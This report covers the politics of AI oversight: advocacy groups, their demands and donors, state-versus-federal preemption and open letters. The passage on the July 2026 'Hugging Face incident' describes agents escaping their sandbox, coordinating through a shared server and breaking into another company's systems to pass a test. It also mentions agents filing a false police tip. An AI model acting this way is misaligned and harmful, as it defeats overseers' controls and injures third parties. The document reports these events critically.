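# Who campaigns for oversight of powerful AI, who opposes it, and how prominent figures have changed position

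## What the dispute is about

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company practices that determine who may build and use artificial intelligence, and on what terms. The public dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Several American bills set the threshold for such models at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Some people want governments to oversee the companies that build these models, and a smaller number want governments to stop development altogether. Opponents argue that rules would slow a valuable industry and let China catch up, or that the companies now asking for rules want them for their own benefit.

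Part of the difficulty is that AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The report found that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but that most such risk management was still voluntary. Much of the dispute is about whether it should stay that way.

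### Who takes part

The campaigners come mostly from civil society, meaning organisations that are neither government nor business, such as charities, campaign groups, unions, churches and professional bodies. Some work only on AI, while others came to it from older causes, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) did from privacy. Their opponents include trade bodies such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), and many investors. The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* describes venture capitalists and founders praising the White House's hands-off stance in October 2026, at one of a series of events that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz organised.

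Company leaders, scientists and politicians are harder to place. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chairs the international safety report. Politicians disagree within their parties as well as between them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the leading bill in the House of Representatives together, while President Trump prefers "self-policing" by the companies. Some people also change sides. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in 2026, now says that voluntary promises are no substitute for law.

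### The ladder of demands

In rough order of stringency, the demands would require a developer to do the following.

1. Disclosure: publish how it tests for severe dangers and what the tests found.
2. Incident reporting: tell a government office when a model escapes control or causes grave harm.
3. Independent audit: open its records and models to outside assessors.
4. Licensing: obtain a regulator's permission to develop or release a model, and keep to the conditions.
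5. Liability: pay for damage that its models do.
6. Pacing: develop more slowly, by agreement with rivals or under a law, without stopping.
7. Pause: halt the training of systems above some level for a time.
8. Prohibition: leave a class of system unbuilt until stated conditions hold. The usual target is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
9. International treaty: keep within limits that its own government has accepted jointly with others.

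The order is rough. Liability imposes no duty until something goes wrong, and a rich company might well prefer it to a licence. A treaty could cover only incident reports, but it comes last because rival governments would have to agree to it and because the stricter demands may not hold without it. Amodei concedes this about pacing, saying that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows.

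Bills usually combine several levels of oversight. The July version of Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, would make every frontier developer publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years would have to retain an independent verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. Breaches could cost $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is close to a government-ordered pause. The suspension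 would last 45 days if provisional, or 90 days after a full finding.

The Act would license verifiers rather than developers. An earlier proposal, made by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley in 2023, would have had an independent body register and license companies that build "sophisticated general purpose AI models", according to Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023). On liability, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy, argues that Congress should decide in advance who pays for AI accidents instead of leaving it to the courts, so that companies do not pass the cost of their risks to everyone else. Senator Bernie Sanders is pushing for some of the strictest measures, including a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

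Knowing that someone "supports regulation" reveals little about the rules they want. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reported a debate on 1 December 2026 in which Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, CCIA head Matt Schruers and EPIC head Alan Butler agreed that AI needs more oversight. Fiefia wanted states to keep their powers over matters such as deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks. Schruers wanted one national standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that any state has passed.

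The same thing happened on a larger scale in June, when Obernolte and Trahan circulated a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because of a clause on state law.

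### State law, federal law and preemption

In the United States, both Congress and the 50 state legislatures can regulate AI companies. Where their laws conflict, federal law overrides state law, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Sykes and Vanatko, 2023) traces this rule to the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land".

How much state law a federal law overrides depends on its wording. Duke Sanford School of Public Policy (2022) distinguishes floor preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and states may be stricter, from ceiling preemption, under which they may not. Suppose California required two safety audits a year and Congress then required one. California's rule would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling, which would leave a company that had lobbied for the federal law with fewer duties than before.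 So a campaigner for strict rules may oppose a federal safety bill, and a company may support it.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office said it had the laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a revised outline that would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed. The outline leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective", a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

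The Trump administration has tried to achieve the same goal without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, sought comment on a proposed statement that federal policy already overrides some state AI laws. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this.

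White House pressure can stop a state AI bill even where the legal power to override it is doubtful. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill by Fiefia, himself a Republican, cleared a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate, though no federal law had overridden it.

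### The legal forms of an advocacy group

American campaigners and their opponents work through the same three kinds of organisation. Two take their names from sections of the tax code.

| Form | What it may do | What it may not do | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Research, public education, a limited amount of lobbying | Support or oppose candidates | Generally need not name its donors publicly; gifts are tax-deductible |
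| 501(c)(4) | Lobby without limit, do some election work | Make elections its main activity | Generally need not name its donors publicly |
| Super PAC | Raise and spend unlimited sums on elections | Give money to candidates or parties, or coordinate with them | Reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission |

Super PACs date from 2010, when court rulings removed the limits on independent election spending. The ban on coordination covers even spending at a candidate's suggestion, according to *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, an archived Federal Election Commission page. *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, from the Congressional Research Service, points out that a super PAC must report its donors, but the original source of the money may stay hidden. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public record may show only the name of the 501(c)(4). A campaign can set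 up a charity, a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC side by side, so a reader who looks only at the charity will miss most of the campaign's political work.

### From 2015 to December 2026

In 2015 researchers signed an early open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, and OpenAI began as a non-profit. A letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. That November governments held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, followed by summits in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI risks on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump issued his order against such laws.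 In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at breaking into computer systems, and Bullock says Washington's attitude shifted markedly from then. The Hugging Face incident happened in July, the same month the FRONTIER Act was introduced. In September the company heads endorsed pacing, and later that month six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. In the November elections Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting her bill, and might advance it without Obernolte.

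### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The test ran many copies of the models as agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. Each agent ran in an isolated virtual computer, but the isolation failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents used a shared software server as a message board to swap methods for reaching the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for material that would help them pass the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents involved in the unsanctioned exchange at about 1,200.

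Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But in the logs that OpenAI published, an agent noted in its reasoning that the intrusion was "arguably unauthorized", and the work continued. The agents took limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers.

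The order of discovery matters more to the politics than the technique used. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on the 19th, its staff linked it to the intrusion on the 20th, and OpenAI (2026) announced its part on the 21st. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know the extent of this activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on.

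OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Fortune (2026), it limited their investigation to events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the signs in May and most of a later episode in which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

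OpenAI called the affair a "warning shot" and wrote that it would pace capabilities when safety required it. One of the outside investigators wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. The incident may be less alarming than that, since the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Even so, loss of control over AI agents had been a hypothetical argument until this incident, which had a victim, and both campaigners and company leaders cite it.

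Other companies disclosed during 2026 that their models had been involved in cyberattacks. In October Anthropic reported that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House, which had celebrated an entirely voluntary accord only weeks earlier, responded that notification was "not optional".

### How to tell whether someone has changed position

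A public figure can quickly adopt a new opinion and lose almost nothing by it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied a related problem, which is how governments and companies can make their intentions on AI believable. Its answer is the costly signal, a statement or action that brings the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. The same idea can be used to test how believable a change of position is, using four kinds of evidence, ordered from least to most costly.

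Public statements are the least risky way to take a position. Essays, interviews and signatures on open letters expose the speaker to little beyond embarrassment. The White House accord also belongs in this category, despite the ceremony, because it is 308 words long and the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

Endorsing a specific bill is a stronger commitment than supporting regulation in general, because a bill has definitions, penalties and an effective date. But the strength of that commitment also depends on the bill's preemption clause. A company may give up nothing by endorsing a mild federal law that cancels stricter state laws.

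Money and lobbying show what a person or company works for when few people are watching. If a firm praises oversight in public but funds a super PAC against supporters of oversight, its praise should not count as a change of position. This test works best for companies and investors, because most scientists have no lobbying budget to examine.

The strongest evidence of where a person or company stands is an act that binds them or requires a sacrifice. A company might delay a model or sign a contract that gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, continuing access to its laboratories like an employee's. A politician might vote against the party leadership, and an employee might resign and forfeit shares.

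David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, applied much the same standard to the September statements. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Taking an expensive step does not prove conviction either. OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs after the July incident, which was certainly expensive, but its agents had just taken over part of its research network, and it would have had to repair the network whatever its leaders believed about regulation.

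## The advocacy organisations, what they want and who funds them

Advocacy groups are easier to classify than company heads. Most began with a particular harm in mind, and how much they ask of developers depends largely on that harm. Some fear that people will lose control of AI altogether. Others formed to pass bills, to defend civil rights and privacy, or to protect children, workers and families.

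### Groups that fear a catastrophe

The oldest of these groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Its staff spent most of two decades on mathematical research into how to control a machine cleverer than humans. They came to believe this research would not succeed in time, and now put most of their effort into persuading the public and governments. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence.

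The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has more money and a wider range of allies. It dates from 2014, and according to its *Finances* page, Elon Musk soon afterwards funded the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. FLI works through open letters, lobbying and coalitions, and wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Dan Hendrycks co-founded in San Francisco in 2022, combines research with lobbying and has mostly backed milder measures, such as safety testing.

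ControlAI, led by its founder Andrea Miotti, is a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States. It has drafted bills for both countries and made several viral videos about the danger of human extinction. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is a federation of volunteer groups in more than 15 countries. It wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, secured by a binding treaty. It has run on less than $600,000 in total since it began, and in 2026 its staff warned supporters that the money would run out in October. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

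### Groups that work on bills

Encode began in 2020, when Sneha Revanur, then 15, organised students against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. It now lobbies for laws on frontier models. In 2025 Encode and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, were among the sponsors of SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help write it and build support for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies Congress. Its leader, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman who also co-founded Public First, a network that spends money on elections.

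These groups usually ask for disclosure, incident reporting and audits, partly because such measures have a chance of passing. Someone who shares MIRI's fears could still choose to work this way, believing that a modest law now makes a stricter one easier later. That belief could be wrong, since legislators who have passed a modest law may feel they have dealt with the matter.

### Civil rights, privacy and corporate power

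EPIC, founded in 1994, works mostly through courts and agencies. The Supreme Court cited a brief by Alan Butler, now EPIC's president, when it ruled in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search a phone. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC uses the same methods on AI. In July 2026, EPIC argued against preemption in formal comments to the FTC. It also objected to the law that Colorado's governor signed in May to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, saying the new law drops many safety and testing requirements.

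Several groups in this family grew out of research. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, after face-detection software failed to register her face until she put on a white mask. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, studies how AI concentrates money and power in a few companies. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, a year after her disputed exit from Google, so that researchers could study AI without depending on the companies that sell it. Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, and the Tech Oversight Project, started in 2022, took up AI after campaigning more broadly against corporate power.

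Most of these groups want bias audits, privacy rights, liability for harm and bans on particular uses, such as face recognition by the police. A few go further. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *33 Leaders Standing Up to Big Tech in the Age of A.I* profiles Yeshimabeit Milner of Data for Black Lives, who wants to abolish "Big Data" as a form of social and political control. Many of the rules these groups seek would bind the employers, police forces and landlords that use AI, but not its developers.

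### Children, workers and families

Common Sense Media, founded in 2003, is best known for telling parents which films and apps suit their children. It now also rates chatbots and lobbies for limits on those that form emotional bonds with minors. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, is worried about the same chatbots and publishes polls to show Republican politicians that their voters are also worried.

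The AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions representing some 15 million workers, is the largest organisation involved. Its Tech Institute wants stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection, retraining that workers help to design, and a voice for workers in AI research. It also rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, which most of the other groups don't address. Unlike a research institute, a union can negotiate some of these demands into a contract without waiting for legislation.

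### Where they agree and where they part

| Family | Examples | Usual place on the ladder | Demands outside the ladder | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | MIRI, FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI, CAIS | Pause, prohibition, treaty; CAIS usually asks for less | Few | Open letters, briefings for lawmakers, protest |
| Frontier bills | Encode, ARI, Secure AI Project | Disclosure, incident reporting, audit | Protection for whistleblowers | Drafting bills, lobbying |
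| Civil rights, privacy and accountability | EPIC, AI Now, DAIR, Algorithmic Justice League, Public Citizen, Tech Oversight Project | Disclosure, audit, liability | Privacy rights, bans on particular uses | Lawsuits, research, comments to agencies |
| Children, workers and families | Common Sense Media, AFL-CIO, Institute for Family Studies | Liability; testing of chatbots before release, which is close to licensing | Age limits, bargaining rights, copyright | Product ratings, polls, lobbying, union contracts |

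Opposition to preemption unites these groups more than anything else. If a federal law cancelled state AI laws, nearly every group would lose something it had won or hoped to win. Encode would lose a transparency law, EPIC a privacy rule, and Common Sense Media a limit on chatbots. They can therefore oppose preemption together without agreeing on what should replace the state laws. The alliance might split, though, if some groups were offered a federal law they wanted. A group that cares mainly about catastrophe could reasonably give up state laws in exchange for a strict federal one on frontier models, but EPIC would gain little from that deal if state rules on bias or privacy were cancelled too.

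FLI's more positive effort is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. It is backed by 313 organisations and more than 900 people, from the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. Max Tegmark, FLI's founder and chair, helped to coordinate it, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The declaration's 34 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. They also include labels on AI-generated content, tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

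The list is long enough for any group to find something in it to support, so it is hard to tell from a signature which principles a group would spend money or votes on. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached its own statement, which supports "the spirit" of the principles and affirms the five headings under which they appear, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge". None of those headings mentions superintelligence, nor do any of the eight policies that the institute lists for itself. The coalition clearly agrees that companies should answer for harm, but it is harder to tell how many of its 313 organisations would fight for the ban.

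Campaigners also disagree about open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run or alter it. People who fear catastrophe point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are out. The Mozilla Foundation and many academic researchers favour openness because it lets outsiders inspect models and keeps a handful of companies from controlling them. The groups are also divided over whether present or future harms should come first, and researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly co-author papers within their own field.

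### The donors

FLI owes its independence to a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He gave it a large holding of Shiba Inu tokens, a joke cryptocurrency. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, values the gift at $665.8 million. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, an item from a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that FLI sold the tokens for around $500 million. The tokens probably lost value between the gift and the sale. Buterin had expected FLI to raise between $10 million and $25 million from them.

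The Future of Life Institute has needed few other donors since the Buterin gift. InfluenceWatch puts the institute's 2023 income at $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000. In 2025 the institute again did little fundraising and covered the shortfall with money it treats as an endowment. PauseAI's entire budget since 2023 is about a thousandth of the Buterin gift.

Buterin, FLI's largest donor, no longer feels closely aligned with it. He objects that it moved from a broad agenda on threats to human survival towards cultural and political advocacy about AI, and he considers some of the safeguards it favours too fragile. But he has no say in how FLI spends his gift because he gave it without conditions, which is rare for a donation of that size.

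Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded more of the field than anyone else. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple have links to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of CSET, the Georgetown centre whose work on costly signals appears above, and in 2017 it committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

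Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that in 2025 he moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity. He can no longer profit from it personally, but if the charity still holds the shares, its funding for future grants depends partly on the success of a company that the grantees want to regulate.

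Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to build Skype, is the other large individual donor. He co-founded FLI, gives tens of millions of dollars a year through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other routes, and was an early investor in Anthropic. The newsletter writer bradleclerc says in *Closing the Gap* that almost all of the money for AI safety comes from "two guys", presumably Tallinn and Moskovitz. This omits Buterin, but the field does depend on very few people.

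Money for AI ethics used to come in smaller grants from universities, government agencies and progressive foundations. Ford, MacArthur and Kapor, for instance, helped fund the launch of DAIR. In October 2025 ten foundations, including those three, announced Humanity AI, a pool of $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation co-chairs it with the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, which has also backed the Tech Oversight Project. Its listed areas are democracy, education, culture, labour and security, and do not include technical work on controlling advanced AI.

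Bradleclerc calls Humanity AI's pool about four times what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety in a year, although the pool covers five years. Spread evenly, it would pay out $100 million a year, compared with about $125 million for Open Philanthropy by bradleclerc's estimate. The two sides are much closer in resources than they were, but Humanity AI divides its money among several subjects and at least ten boards of trustees.

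### An "epistemic community"

Shared donors are one sign of closer ties among the people who fear an AI catastrophe. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping circles have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with clear shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Its members came from effective altruism, the study of threats to human survival, and longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should count heavily in decisions now.

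The paper examines four activities that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. It illustrates the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, follows the debates on the forums and chooses a career to reduce the risk. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers that circulate on the same forums. People like her now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and they bring the community's assumptions with them. Funding helped this process, especially in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund made large grants to people and groups in the field. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt that year.

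This account fits MIRI far better than the AFL-CIO or EPIC, which have separate histories and donors, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out the AI ethics groups. People who read the same forecasts and apply to the same funders may mistake one another's agreement for independent confirmation, though a common background does not make the community's claims false. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how these researchers, by building an intellectual world of their own, escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

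*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, maps who works with whom on AI safety publications and finds that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to the companies. This is evidence that the community is not completely sealed off, but it also means that some of the people assessing the companies' products have worked closely with those companies.

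### Horizon's fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico accused Open Philanthropy of using its money to gain influence inside the government. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, set out the findings. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators leading work on AI for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two committees that were drafting AI rules.

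The arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows a non-profit to pay the salary of someone who works in a federal office. Horizon gives its recruits about ten weeks of part-time training, introduces them to offices that want technical help, and pays them for a year or two. Most earned $105,000 a year in 2023, well below what they could earn at an AI company.

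Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately. They also saw a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write the laws that would govern it.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had run the programme independently from the start, that Horizon takes no positions on policy, and that fellows and their host offices decide what to work on. Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to get a particular policy. He defended including fellows from AI companies, arguing that some former employees are among the companies' sharper critics and that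 government needs such people because it cannot leave an important technology to the companies.

The placements look bipartisan. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and says the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. Someone close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagree about effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who joined Biden's White House under the 1970 Act, said in his defence that he answered only to the president and senior staff, and that Trump has used the same power to hire AI experts.

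Proof that a fellow changed a law is harder to find. The Examiner's best example is Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports, but so do many people who simply distrust China, and Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had any part in the bill. Blumenthal's case is just as ambiguous. His 2023 licensing proposal would have imposed rules on developers, although large companies may get licences more easily than small rivals.

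Zwetsloot's rule against directing fellows also leaves part of the complaint unanswered. A donor need not give instructions if applicants already share its view of what matters, and Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community can produce such people. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, but most of them could still share one.

Horizon's finances are only partly public. It received about $30 million in gifts from 2022 to 2024, according to tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of that. Nearly 60 percent came through donor-advised funds, accounts at large charities that let donors choose the recipients without being publicly named. The filings therefore don't show whether Horizon has as many different donors as it claims or whether a few gave most of the money.

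The sums are small by Washington standards. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent body, while five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But Horizon's fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

### The turn to professional organising

For years the donors who feared catastrophe paid mostly for research and policy papers. This produced many proposals but few voters who cared about them. In June 2025 the Waging Nonviolence analysis *Where is the AI safety movement?* found no mass movement holding AI to account, despite AI's effects on jobs and surveillance. PauseAI's staff make the same argument from experience. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them in February 2026 that she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act.

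Humans in Control (HIC) is trying to provide that support in the United States. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow took over as executive director on 10 August. Warnow co-founded the climate campaign 350.org, helped to organise the People's Climate March and has worked on congressional and presidential campaigns. Gates stepped aside because the group needed someone who knew how to build a large organisation over several years.

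HIC uses what organisers call the "snowflake" model, in which paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams. HIC is concentrating on states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, because candidates at that stage are still forming their positions and a few well-prepared volunteers at a small event can question them directly. It hopes that whoever wins the presidency will take executive action on AI early in 2029. In the long term, it wants a verifiable international agreement that no country or company will build superintelligence without strong evidence that people can control it. HIC has a charity and a 501(c)(4), and the 501(c)(4) pays for the work that involves candidates.

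The group presents itself differently to different audiences. Its public donation page opens with children, families and communities. The announcement of Warnow's appointment puts the international agreement first, and appeared on LessWrong, a web forum at the centre of the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. HIC does not hide the connection, though an opponent could call the difference a bait and switch. Its staff list among their own doubts that people may care about scams, job losses and surveillance without wanting to organise against the loss of human control.

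They also worry that in-person groups may grow too slowly for 2028, that conservatives may not trust an organisation that has yet to build a politically diverse team, and that volunteers might campaign for policies that do nothing about the risks HIC cares about most. HIC's staff wrote that people were clearly willing to join, but that it was too early to judge whether volunteers would stay and run teams without close supervision. A plan that produces results in 2029 will also seem late to anyone who expects superintelligence before then. HIC responds that trained leaders and local groups can switch to another target if events move faster.

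HIC accepts money from employees of frontier AI companies but refuses it from their founders and top executives. This policy should protect it from the most obvious version of the complaint against Horizon, although early employees may be very rich too. A second new group, Irreplaceable, also hopes to build a broad movement for federal policy that would protect freedoms, share the economic gains and prevent superintelligence. Both groups combine jobs, liberties and human survival in one programme, as FLI did in its declaration, but they will have to persuade people to volunteer as well as sign.

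## Open letters and public statements

An open letter costs much less than a volunteer movement, and newspapers around the world can carry it the day it comes out. A small group writes a short text and asks well-known people to sign it before publication. Their names attract journalists, and politicians can cite the letter as evidence that experts are worried.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff at the institute (FLI) wrote the March 2023 letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several other groups. The other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. It then appeared on social media before FLI was ready, and someone maliciously added the names of people who had not signed. FLI now checks email addresses, filters out duplicates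 and has a member of staff review the names.

A letter can be useful even if nobody does what it asks. A researcher who worries about AI may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would disagree. Once hundreds of them have signed a letter, she knows they share her worry, and they know that she knows. Organisers call this "common knowledge", and two of the statements described below give it as their purpose.

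Organisers also have to decide how specific to make their demands. Governments can enact a precise demand, but each detail gives some people a reason not to sign, so a vaguer letter attracts more signatories while committing them to less.

### From more research to a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first letter on AI, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January 2015. It recommended more research on making AI safe and useful, and did not call for any work to stop. Almost every important figure in the field could agree to that. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, reported over 70 signatories at the launch. The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Nvidia's chief executive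 Jensen Huang, and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory. By 2026 the total had reached 11,251.

The next major letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked for much more. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories would not. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits. The letter also listed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm.

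Musk, Bengio, Russell and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter. Sam Altman did not, and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". FLI answered that the computing power used in training was a reasonable measure of a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

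The number of signatures is uncertain. One count from that spring was over 50,000, but a year later FLI's executive director put it at more than 30,000 (Aguirre, 2024, *The Pause Letter*), and FLI's page has since shown 31,810. The first count may have included names that FLI had not yet checked.

### What the pause letter's signatories wanted

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred whose email addresses were public, and to nearly every early signatory with a link to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the two were taking a course. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions in response, and spoke to 21 people.

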